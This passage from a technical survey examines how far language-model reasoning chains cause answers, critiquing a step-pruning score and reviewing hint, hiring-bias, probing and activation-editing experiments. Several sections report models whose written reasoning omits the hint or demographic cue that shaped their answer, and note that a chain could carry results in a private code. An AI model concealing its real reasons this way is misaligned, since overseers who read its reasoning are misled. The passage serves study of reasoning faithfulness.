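Nikankin and colleagues analyse only the shortest sufficient prefix, partly because a full chain may contain several sufficient subsets. This removes alternative derivations that come later, but the prefix may still contain more than one core. In the egg chain, the final step could form one core with the first mention of "12" and another with the second.

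If adding steps never makes a sufficient subset insufficient, leave-one-out deletion finds exactly the steps that all sufficient subsets share. When deleting a step makes the full chain insufficient, every smaller subset without that step is insufficient too, so every sufficient subset contains the step. Otherwise, the rest of the chain is a sufficient subset without it. In the example, no step is in every sufficient subset, although the model cannot answer when all three steps are removed. Real chains can violate the assumption, because adding a mistaken step can make a sufficient subset insufficient.

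An experimenter can look for alternatives by repeating the greedy search in many random orders and recording how often each step is kept. A step that is kept every time is hard to replace, while one that is kept half the time probably has a substitute. The frequencies also depend on the search procedure. With A, B and C, the search ends with A alone in two-thirds of the possible orders and with B and C in the other third. These shares come from counting deletion orders, so they don't measure how much the model relied on either calculation in writing its answer.

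## A joint score for reasoning steps

A search for a sufficient subset only sorts steps into those to keep and those to remove. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) instead gives each step a score that estimates Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), with the correct answer as the target. The researchers use this score to shorten reasoning chains.

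### PS for a chain, PN for a step

Let $S=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ be a reasoning chain for a given question, $y$ the correct answer, and $A_S$ the answer the model would give if an experimenter set the chain to $S$. To test step $s_t$, the experimenter keeps the steps before it, puts an incorrect step $\bar s_t$ in its place and has a model write new later steps. Call the resulting chain $S'$. The definitions are then

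$$\mathrm{PS}=P(A_S=y\mid A\ne y,\bar S),\qquad \mathrm{PN}=P(A_{S'}\ne y\mid A=y,S),$$
$$\mathrm{PNS}=P(A_S=y,\;A_{S'}\ne y).$$

Pearl's three probabilities all compare the same cause with the same alternative. Here, PS compares $S$ with another chain $\bar S$, possibly empty, that led to a wrong answer, while PN and PNS compare $S$ with the same chain after one step is altered. Because PS describes the whole chain, a high PS does not show that any particular step is sufficient.

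### How the lemma removes the joint probability

No run follows both $S$ and $S'$, so ordinary rollouts cannot show PNS directly. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the original chain succeeds with certainty, $P(A_S=y)=1$. Every run then either succeeds with both chains or succeeds only with $S$. The share that succeeds with both is the success rate after the replacement, which leaves

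$$\mathrm{PNS}=1-P(A_{S'}=y).$$

If 30 percent of rollouts still reach the correct answer after the replacement, PNS is 0.7. Under the assumption, the score is just the failure rate after a replacement and no longer measures sufficiency.

The appendix also gives a formula for chains that do not always succeed. Assuming exogeneity and monotonicity, PNS is the success rate with $S$ minus the success rate with $S'$. The simpler formula needs neither assumption, but it applies only if $S$ always succeeds. In that case there are no failures that an altered step could turn into successes, so monotonicity holds automatically.

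Yu and colleagues also present a theorem that a chain is certain to succeed if and only if its PS is 1. A chain that always succeeds does have a PS of 1, but the converse is false. In Pearl's coin example, a bet on heads has a PS of 1 but wins only half the time. In their proof, they assume that a correct chain, by its nature, also succeeds in the runs where the alternative would have succeeded, which is what they needed to prove.

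### The algorithm

The method applies the formula to one chain at a time:

1. The model answers once from the original chain. If the answer is wrong, the pruning does not begin.
2. For each step in order, a model writes a replacement, given the question and the preceding steps.
3. A rollout model completes the chain from the replacement $k$ times.
4. A validation model $V$ scores each completed chain, and the score of the step is
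$$1-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}V(S'^{(j)}).$$
5. The algorithm keeps the step if its score is above a threshold $\alpha$ and drops it otherwise.

The paper gives no values for $k$ or $\alpha$, and its printed algorithm differs from the procedure described in its text. The algorithm goes through the chain once and drops single steps, while the text describes deleting everything that depends on a dropped step and repeating the process until all remaining steps pass.

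Yu and colleagues generate replacements in three ways. In the direct version, the model that wrote the chain continues from the preceding steps. In the prompt-based version, it also receives the original step and an instruction to write one with a different meaning. In the external version, a separate model writes the replacement. Yu and colleagues never prompt for an incorrect step, although the definition of PN and the lemma both require one. In practice, the score therefore measures whether a model needs the step, rather than whether an error there would mislead it.

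One of the paper's illustrations is the problem "Compute $99^2+99+1$ in your head." Take this invented chain:

- Step 1: "$99^2=(100-1)^2=9{,}801$."
- Step 2: "Adding 99 gives 9,900."
- Step 3: "Adding 1 gives 9,901."

The single check succeeds, since the chain ends in 9,901. Suppose $k$ is 10, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the replacement for step 1 is "$99^2+99=99\times100$". Nine of the ten rollouts then reach 9,901, and one makes an error. The validation model accepts eight of the nine correct rollouts and rejects the ninth because that rollout skips a line. Step 1 scores $1-0.8=0.2$, which is below $\alpha$, so the algorithm drops it.

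The score correctly shows that the model can reach the answer by another route. But the original chain used the 9,801 from step 1, and without that step it begins "Adding 99 gives 9,900", with no indication of what the 99 is added to. The low score depended on a factorization that is not in the pruned chain. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for tests that regenerate the later text, since the new text may correct the damage or take another route. The printed algorithm does not check that the shortened chain is still sufficient after each deletion, whereas Nikankin and colleagues delete a step only if the rest still passes.

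The algorithm also requires the replacement and everything after it to differ in meaning from the original step and its continuation. In the example, both routes end by adding 1 to 9,900. A strict filter would discard every rollout that ends this way, including all the successful ones, and step 1 would then seem necessary.

### Chains before and after pruning

Yu and colleagues applied the method to four benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The table shows two of their six set-ups. In one, Qwen2.5-72B wrote both the chains and the prompt-based replacements. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the replacements. The paper gives lengths in tokens, but Yu and colleagues counted pieces of text separated by spaces, so the figures are closer to word counts.

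| Benchmark | Chains by | Length in words | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-72B | 114 → 34 | 8.1 → 2.3 | 90.0% → 95.8% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 452 → 135 | 6.7 → 3.2 | 99.0% → 99.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 109 → 90 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 75.6% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 368 → 168 | 7.6 → 3.1 | 87.1% → 94.9% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-72B | 282 → 179 | 9.2 → 5.5 | 82.6% → 86.6% |
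| | DeepSeek-R1 | 829 → 215 | 29.7 → 6.1 | 93.2% → 97.6% |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-72B | 531 → 512 | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 26.7% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 3,053 → 1,639 | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

Qwen's chains shrank by 70 percent on GSM8K but by only 4 percent on AIME. The small reduction on AIME doesn't show that nearly every step matters, because when a model usually fails a problem, most rollouts fail whatever replaces the step, so every step gets a high score and stays. The averages may also include the many chains that failed the first check and were never candidates for pruning.

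The accuracy gains are harder to explain. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy rose from 90 to 95.8 percent, so more than half of the chains that were wrong at the start must have become correct. The algorithm prunes only chains that were already correct, which can't fix the wrong ones. The abstract mentions adding missing steps, but the printed algorithm has no procedure for this.

Knowing the correct answer makes such a gain easy to produce. If a model has a one-in-four chance of solving a failed problem on each new attempt, and someone keeps the first attempt that matches the known answer, three attempts will solve about 58 percent of the failed problems. Yu and colleagues may not have done this, but their procedure uses the correct answers before pruning, and those aren't available for new questions. The accuracies after pruning therefore describe the quality of a set of edited chains and don't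 show how well a model would do by itself.

Yu and colleagues also report that the average PNS of the steps rose after pruning, in samples of 15 and 30 problems per setting, and take this to confirm that the retained steps are more necessary. Some rise is inevitable when a method removes the lowest-scoring steps. If three steps score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their average is 0.4, and dropping the first two raises it to 0.9 without changing the third. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found a similar rise, from 0.41 to 0.88, using a related test that scores rollouts only by their final answers. Its ten questions are too few to show how common redundant steps are, and the same selection effect applies.

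### Pruned chains as examples and as training data

Yu and colleagues found better evidence that the pruned chains are useful by giving them to models and then testing the models on new questions without the answers. They first tried in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples but the model is not trained on them. They gave four models three examples, each with the original solution and its pruned version. Compared with a prompt containing ordinary long examples, this shortened the output in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, by 25 to 77 percent. Accuracy rose in nine.

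DeepSeek-V3, for instance, used 137 words instead of 599 on MATH-500, and its accuracy rose from 93.2 to 96.2 percent. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B used 30 percent fewer words, but its accuracy fell from 84.0 to 81.2 percent. When told to write at most five words per step, DeepSeek-V3 used only 31 words, but its accuracy was 55.6 percent.

The prompt with pruned examples also had different instructions from the others. It told the model to leave out any step it could remove without affecting correctness, and to learn from the contrast between the long and short solutions. The competing prompts that asked for brevity contained no examples. A fairer test would keep the instructions and show examples shortened at random or by a human editor.

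Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned chains from five sources, including MATH, CommonsenseQA and AIME problems from before 2024. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the models on the same chains before pruning. The table gives the average answer length in words and the accuracy.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Trained on full chains | Trained on pruned chains |
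|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 1,442; 76.4% | 1,457; 81.6% | 912; 78.2% |
| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,325; 84.6% | 1,446; 82.8% | 1,041; 91.7% |
| | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 1,744; 85.8% | 2,043; 59.8% | 1,031; 86.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | R1-Distill-1.5B | 751; 37.6% | 1,271; 43.2% | 740; 47.2% |
| | DeepScaleR-1.5B | 647; 41.3% | 612; 40.8% | 601; 47.2% |
| | Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 936; 72.4% | 950; 66.4% | 920; 72.9% |

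Across these benchmarks, as well as GSM8K and the 2025 AIME problems, pruned chains gave higher accuracy than full chains in every comparison but one of twelve, the distilled R1 model on MATH-500. On AIME, all three models kept their original accuracy while writing 26 to 59 percent less. This is good evidence that a model can learn from pruned chains to reason more briefly.

The result is weaker evidence for the causal score because Yu and colleagues did not include a comparison with chains cut to the same length by some other rule. They also checked every training chain by hand for sufficiency, necessity, conciseness and quality, so their judgment may have contributed to the result.

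### One correct run is not certain success

The algorithm treats a single correct answer as proof that a chain always succeeds, but a chain that succeeds 70 percent of the time would pass this check 70 percent of the time. Even ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 75 percent.

Holding the entire original chain fixed, including its last line, makes the assumption more plausible, because the model can usually copy the answer. But the comparison is then unfair to the replacement, because it sets a finished solution against one that the model mostly still has to write. Suppose that rollouts succeed 70 percent of the time whether they start just after the original step or just after the replacement. The step made no difference on average, yet it scores 0.3.

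*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) shows that such failures occur even after a correct first step. The experimenters gave models a first step that contained all the reasoning needed for the correct answer, but removed the answer itself. Some runs still ended in a wrong answer, apparently because the model began to consider alternatives.

If the success rate is $p$ with the original step and $r$ with the replacement, the score $1-r$ can exceed the upper bound on PNS, which is the smaller of $p$ and $1-r$. With $p=0.6$ and $r=0.2$, for example, the score is 0.8 but PNS cannot exceed 0.6. To correct this, the experimenter would also sample $k$ rollouts from just after the original step and report both rates, which would roughly double the number of rollouts.

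### What the validation model judges

The lemma requires the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer, but according to Yu and colleagues, the validation model also checks whether the new chain is coherent and logically sound. For $99^2+99+1$, nine of the ten rollouts reached the correct answer, so the lemma would give 0.1. The score was 0.2 because the validation model rejected one of those nine for its reasoning.

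The difference could be much larger. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether each reasoning step follows from a supplied text, found that 49.5 percent of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Some models relied on remembered facts that happened to be true, and others corrected themselves later. Suppose every rollout from a replacement step reached the correct answer, but half of the rollouts contained a faulty step. A strict validation model would give the original step a score of 0.5, although the step was not necessary for the answer.

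Judging the reasoning makes sense when building training data, because correct answers reached by bad arguments are undesirable there. But the score then estimates how often the replacement leads to an unacceptable chain, which is not PNS. An experimenter who wants both measures can record correctness and coherence separately for each rollout.

### Can a wrong step help?

If success may not be certain, the natural choice is the appendix's other formula, $p-r$. This formula assumes monotonicity, which here means that a wrong step never turns a failure into a success.

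A glaring error, however, might prompt a model to recheck its work and find a second mistake that it would otherwise have missed. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, avoids assuming monotonicity for a related reason. It found that giving a model an incorrect answer to part of a task can lead to better reasoning later than giving it no answer, because even a wrong answer can supply a structure to follow. This shows that wrong content is not always harmful, but it doesn't directly refute the assumption of Yu and colleagues, because the study compared wrong answers with missing ones rather than with correct steps.

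Chance alone can also break monotonicity, as it can for a single token. Suppose the original, correct step leads to success in 90 percent of runs and the wrong replacement in 60 percent, with independent random draws after each. Then 6 percent of runs would fail with the original step and succeed with the replacement ($0.1\times0.6$). PNS is $0.9\times0.4=0.36$, while $p-r$ is 0.30 and the score $1-r$ is 0.40. The choice of formula matters little here because the step has a large effect and the original chain rarely fails.

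Exogeneity is less of a problem. Yu and colleagues define it to mean that each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps, which is true of a language model writing from a fixed prefix. But when a separate model writes the replacement and the continuation, the score measures what that model can do without the step. Yu and colleagues describe the external model as stronger, yet the set-up in the table uses DeepSeek-V3 to test chains by DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model. V3 may need a step that R1 could easily do without.

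### Scoring sufficiency separately

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, object that the method of Yu and colleagues only tests a step with all the earlier steps intact. This makes a step that repeats earlier content seem useless, even if the model could rely on it when the earlier content is wrong. Zhao, Sun and colleagues therefore base their True-Thinking Score on two comparisons. In both, they change the numbers in a step by 1 to 3, force an answer immediately afterwards, and measure how much the probability of the model's own final answer changes. The first comparison leaves the earlier steps intact, while the second also changes the numbers in those steps to test whether the step can lead to the answer without their support.

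In the egg example from the discussion of redundancy, suppose that changing the second "12" lowers the probability of 420 from 0.96 to 0.95 when the first "12" is intact, and from 0.70 to 0.10 when the first is also wrong. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.01 and 0.60, which is about 0.31. A test of necessity alone would have measured only the effect with the first "12" intact, 0.01.

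Zhao and colleagues still found many steps with almost no influence under this score. On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B and over 30 percent of those by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, scored 0.005 or less. The test forces an answer immediately after the step, so it may miss plans that affect the answer only through later text. The rollouts of Yu and colleagues would capture those plans. Reporting the two effects separately is also more informative, because averaging them hides the distinction the score was designed to make. A step with effects of 0.3 and 0.3 gets the same score as one with effects of 0 and 0.6.

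### From steps to single tokens

Yu and colleagues list the choice of threshold, the computation needed to estimate PNS and the quality of the replacements as open problems, and warn that performance may fall on very complex tasks. The first three problems would become more serious if the method scored single tokens. It would need much more computation, and it would be unclear what should replace many of the tokens. A wrong number can replace "9,801", but there is no incorrect version of "the" or "so", and a rule that the new text must differ in meaning is hard to apply to a comma. Dropping a low-scoring token could also leave an ungrammatical sentence. If the validation model penalized awkward wording after a replacement, tokens needed only for grammar would get high scores.

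For single tokens, the most problematic assumption would be that the model always succeeds with the original token. Suppose it succeeds in 80 percent of rollouts with the original token and 78 percent with a replacement. The token's effect is 2 percentage points, but its score is 0.22, because the score includes the 20 percent of rollouts that fail even with the original token. A token with no effect would score 0.20. A threshold of 0.1 would keep both tokens, and a threshold of 0.5 would drop both. The same error would rarely change the decision to keep a reasoning step whose replacement lowers success from 80 to 10 percent, since its effect is 70 percentage points and its score is 0.90. To rank tokens by their effects, the experimenter would need to subtract the failure rate with the original token from each score.

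## What the tests show about the computation inside the model

Even an exact score for a token measures only how the written token affects the answer. It doesn't show that the model reached the answer by the reasoning the token expresses.

Suppose a model is asked whether 91 is prime, writes "The digits of 91 add up to 10, so 91 is not prime" and answers "no". If an experimenter changes "not" to "clearly", the model will probably answer "yes", so "not" is necessary for the answer. But the digits of 19 also add up to 10, and 19 is prime. If the model gets 19 right as well, it must be using something other than the digit sum, such as a factorization of 91 that it learned in training and didn't write down.

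Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, make a related distinction between causing an answer and justifying it. Someone showing their working for 4 + 7 may remember that the answer is 11 and only then write the steps. The steps justify the answer but did not produce it. The two are harder to separate in a language model, because the steps become part of the input for the answer and can affect it even if the model could have given the same answer without them.

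### A hint that the text never mentions

An experimenter can add a known influence on the answer to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Thought Branches*, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered MMLU exam questions with and without a hint favouring a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong option at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

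They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first few sentences of the chain of thought and sampled 100 rollouts. They repeated this for every sentence in the chain, adding one sentence at a time. The hint could now affect the answer only through the pasted sentences, which the model had written when the hint was still in the prompt.

The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted text got longer, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The paper calls this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint.

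Some of the climb would occur without any hint, because every chain in the test ended in the hinted answer, and longer pieces of a chain that ends in B tend to make B more likely whatever led the model there. Comparing these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would show how much of the climb the hint explains. The gradual climb still matters for necessity tests, because if the influence is spread over dozens of sentences, replacing one may change very little. These tests also keep the prompt fixed, so even a full set of scores for the chain would not measure how much the professor's hint affected the answer.

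The same paper also studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job candidate. The résumé stayed the same while the name varied to suggest a Black or white man or woman. The researchers grouped similar sentences from many chains and measured how the interview rate changed after each kind. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified, for instance, strongly lowered it. The name affected which kinds of sentences the model wrote, which helps explain differences in its decisions. Yet the chains almost never mention ethnicity or gender. A sentence calling the candidate overqualified can therefore help cause a rejection even though the chain omits part of the reason the model wrote that sentence.

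### The factors a model names

Asking a model which factors mattered does not reliably fill such gaps. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two tasks and asked for the three factors that had most influenced each output. Four of the eight were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. In one task, the model matched a client, described by 18 facts such as age and financial goals, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained an ordinary request and three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to extract data.

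The researchers then tested the factors one at a time. A factor's necessity score was the share of trials in which changing or removing it changed the output. Its sufficiency score was the share in which the output stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the other factors. (They call these scores PN and PS, although the second is not Pearl's PS.)

| Average over eight models | Choosing an advisor | Rating risk |
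|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed factor beats a named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beats a named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

With only three factors to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, so the stated order was a poor guide to the measured one. The models were better at naming influential factors than at ranking them, at least for risk. But the omission rates for risk were low largely because of the design, since a model that named three of the risky passages left out at most one. The advisor task had 15 unnamed facts, and the researchers compared the highest-scoring of these with the lowest-scoring of the three named ones. Each score came from three trials, so some of the unnamed facts probably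 scored higher by chance.

In the advisor task, no single ranking of the named facts could have matched the results of both tests, because the correlation between their necessity and sufficiency rankings was only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

GPT-5.4 chose factors better with more reasoning. The share of advisor responses that omitted a fact with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76 percent with reasoning off to 40 percent at high effort, but the order of the named facts did not improve steadily. For risk ratings, the models most often named attempts to bypass safety rules, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the rating more.

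### Predicting importance from activations

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute at each token, indicate which reasoning steps matter. They labeled steps that survived the search for core subsets as important, and steps that they had used gradients to rule out at the start as removable. They left out the remaining steps. They then trained a probe, a small network that predicts a step's label from its activations. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

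The probes were at least 80 percent accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached at most 60 percent when judging from the text which steps were removable. Because a step's activations depend only on the text up to that point, the probes could predict a step's importance before the model had written any later step that used it.

This comparison exaggerates the advantage of activations, because the probe learned from labelled examples while Gemini had only instructions. Classifiers that learned from the same labels but used the words or their meanings scored between the two. The preceding text also matters, since the probe's accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed a step without it.

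The model computes its activations from the prompt and the text, so they cannot contain information that is absent from both. Probes using one model's activations could also predict labels derived from another model, so much of the signal is available to any capable model that processes the same text. Importance therefore seems hard to judge from the wording even though the wording contains the information.

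A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. To test that, an experimenter would have to alter the part of the activations that indicates importance and check whether the model then relied less on the step.

### When the content of the chain must matter

*Ceiling of a Task* gives the strongest evidence that the text matters to the computation. It proves that transformers, the design used by nearly all language models, cannot do well on some tasks without the content of their chain of thought. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers. A longer question adds tokens that the model can process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers, so the model can't perform more steps in sequence. To carry out a longer sequence of operations, the model has to write a token and use it as input for the next pass.

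The paper compares a single pass to a shallow circuit, a network of simple logic gates whose depth does not grow with the input length $n$ and whose size grows no faster than some power of $n$. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority. The ceiling of a task, $\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s)$, is the best accuracy that any such circuit with depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$ can reach. Let $\pi$ be a transformer and $\Phi$ a procedure that replaces its finished chain with text that does not depend on what the chain contained. The necessity theorem states that, for some constants $d$ and $s$,

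$$\mathrm{accuracy}_n(\pi^{\Phi})\le\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s).$$

In the proof, the replacement does not depend on the original chain, so the passes that wrote the chain contribute nothing to the answer. Only the shallow computation that produces the replacement and the pass that produces the answer remain, and together they are still shallow.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed, and the precision of the model's arithmetic grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.
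- The replacement must itself be easy to compute, like filler tokens, random tokens or copies of the question.
- The model must answer at once, without writing new reasoning.

Training does not change the ceiling, but the theorem is informative only if the ceiling is low. The paper's main example uses the group $A_5$, a set of 60 ways to rearrange five objects. The model is given a list of $n$ of these rearrangements and must work out the result of applying them in order. For long lists, the ceiling is about 1/60, no better than guessing. This result relies on a conjecture about circuits ($\mathsf{NC}^1\not\subseteq\mathsf{TC}^0$) that was unproved when the paper appeared in September 2026.

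Small transformers that learned to write the running result after each rearrangement solved lists of up to 128 rearrangements perfectly. When the researchers replaced this chain of written results, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, about the same as the 1.7 percent expected from guessing.

### How far ordinary tasks meet the conditions

The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow, but ordinary questions are usually short. For any fixed input length, a large enough circuit could store every answer. Without a chain, the small transformers could track about 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight. Large models have many more layers, so they may be able to solve a problem of ten simple steps without writing any of them.

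Nobody knows the highest accuracy a transformer could reach without a chain on benchmarks such as MATH-500 and AIME. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, and that of Qwen3-32B by 82 points on the 2024 AIME problems. These models clearly needed their chains, but the drops don't prove that every transformer would, because a trained model can perform far below the best a transformer could do.

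Without a chain, Qwen3 models scored at most 3 percent on the $A_5$ problem, but they did equally badly on the paper's two similar control problems, which a shallow circuit could solve perfectly. The lists also had only 4 to 16 items, too few for the theorem to imply much. The failure without a chain therefore reflects what these models had learned as well as any limit on transformers.

For the same reason, tests that shuffle or shorten a chain are easy to misread. The paper describes two transformers that write identical chains and always answer correctly. One finds the answer by counting which result appears most often, so shuffling the chain doesn't change its answer. The other first checks that each line follows from the last and gives a fixed answer if any line doesn't, so it fails on nearly every shuffled chain. The shuffled text contains the answer in both cases. So whether accuracy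 falls after shuffling depends on how the model uses the text, which can't be determined from the text alone.

The theorem is also compatible with the hint experiment, because it does not require a chain to be readable or truthful. A model could write its running results in a private code that uses the name of one arrangement to stand for another. Erasing the chain would then destroy the model's accuracy, even though the chain, read literally, would be full of false statements.

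When a model can solve a problem from the prompt alone, tests of the text will find little of it necessary and cannot show how the model found the answer.

### Necessity and sufficiency inside the network

Researchers can also run both tests on activations. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did this for periods and question marks, using versions of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma that they had trained on short logic puzzles. A typical puzzle states that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then asks whether Harry is round.

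The necessity test zeroed the activations at the punctuation marks in one layer and left the rest alone. The sufficiency test kept those activations and zeroed the others in that layer. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, in 1 of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

By the later layers, the activations at a punctuation mark contain information from earlier words. Their importance therefore does not mean that GPT-2 reasons with punctuation or would fail if someone deleted a period from the puzzle. The question mark also comes at the end of the puzzle, where the model presumably computes its answer, so its importance in the last layers is unsurprising.

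In one layer of GPT-2, keeping only the question mark's activations gave high accuracy, but keeping all activations except those of the periods gave low accuracy. The second set includes the question mark, so adding activations to a sufficient set made it insufficient. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark's information, and accuracy did fall as they kept more of those tokens.

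Setting activations to zero is an unnatural edit, like inserting text the model would never write. Other parts of the network can also compensate for the edit, making a component look unnecessary even though the model normally uses it.

### When the edit changes the computation

Kang and colleagues found evidence of such compensation after edits to the text. They tested GPT-OSS-20B on 256 additions of three-digit numbers, each with a chain in the same format. For 111 + 435, the chain reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". If the model uses the written 511 to get 541, changing that 511 to 611 should make it write 641.

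The table shows how often the model's next result followed from the false number. In the last two rows, the researchers also fixed the model's attention, which determines how much information each token takes from each earlier one. They copied the attention patterns from runs on other additions.

| Number changed | Attention | Result follows the false number |
|---|---|---|
| first 511 | free | 9.4% |
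| second 511 | free | 21.1% |
| both | free | 100% |
| second 511 | copied from edited runs | 14.7% |
| second 511 | copied from unedited runs | 73.3% |

When both copies of 511 were changed to 611, the model followed them every time, even though 111 + 400 is not 611. When only one copy was changed, the two contradicted each other, and the model often got the correct result from elsewhere, probably from the numbers in the question. Testing either copy alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model mostly ignores the written number.

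In the attention experiment, forcing the model to use the attention pattern from an ordinary run made it follow the false number much more often. Attention copied from edited runs had no such effect, so copying alone does not explain the increase. Editing seems to make the model rely less on the token under test, so the test underestimates how much the model relied on that token in the original run.

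Inserting the false number's activations in the middle layers usually led to the false result, but inserting them in the earliest or latest layers usually did not. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers detect inconsistencies and that the model adjusts before it computes the sum.

The 73.3 percent does not directly measure the model's normal reliance either. Fixing attention is another artificial intervention, and it may make the model use a path it would otherwise seldom use. The chains were also standardized, so their wording was not always what the model would have written. Changing both copies avoids the problem with fixing attention and needs no access to the model's internals, but the experimenter has to know where the copies are.

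After many of the edits, the model gave some probability to the result that followed from the false number and some to the original result, which suggests that the two paths often operate together. A written step can therefore be only partly responsible for the next one, even in a single run.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly identified and corrected the error in 73.3 percent of them, carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3 percent, and added a step that cancelled it in another 10 percent. For example, one chain for 252 + 175 continued from a false 500 with "252 + 500 - 325". The researchers regard this as justifying an answer that the model already had. But this step requires only the fact that 500 − 325 is 175, the number in the question, so it could also be a correction that doesn't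 mention the error.

The remaining 13.3 percent are clearer. In one chain for 148 + 753, the written working led to 601, but the model then gave the correct sum, 901. At least after the edit, the model must have found that answer by a route not written in the working.
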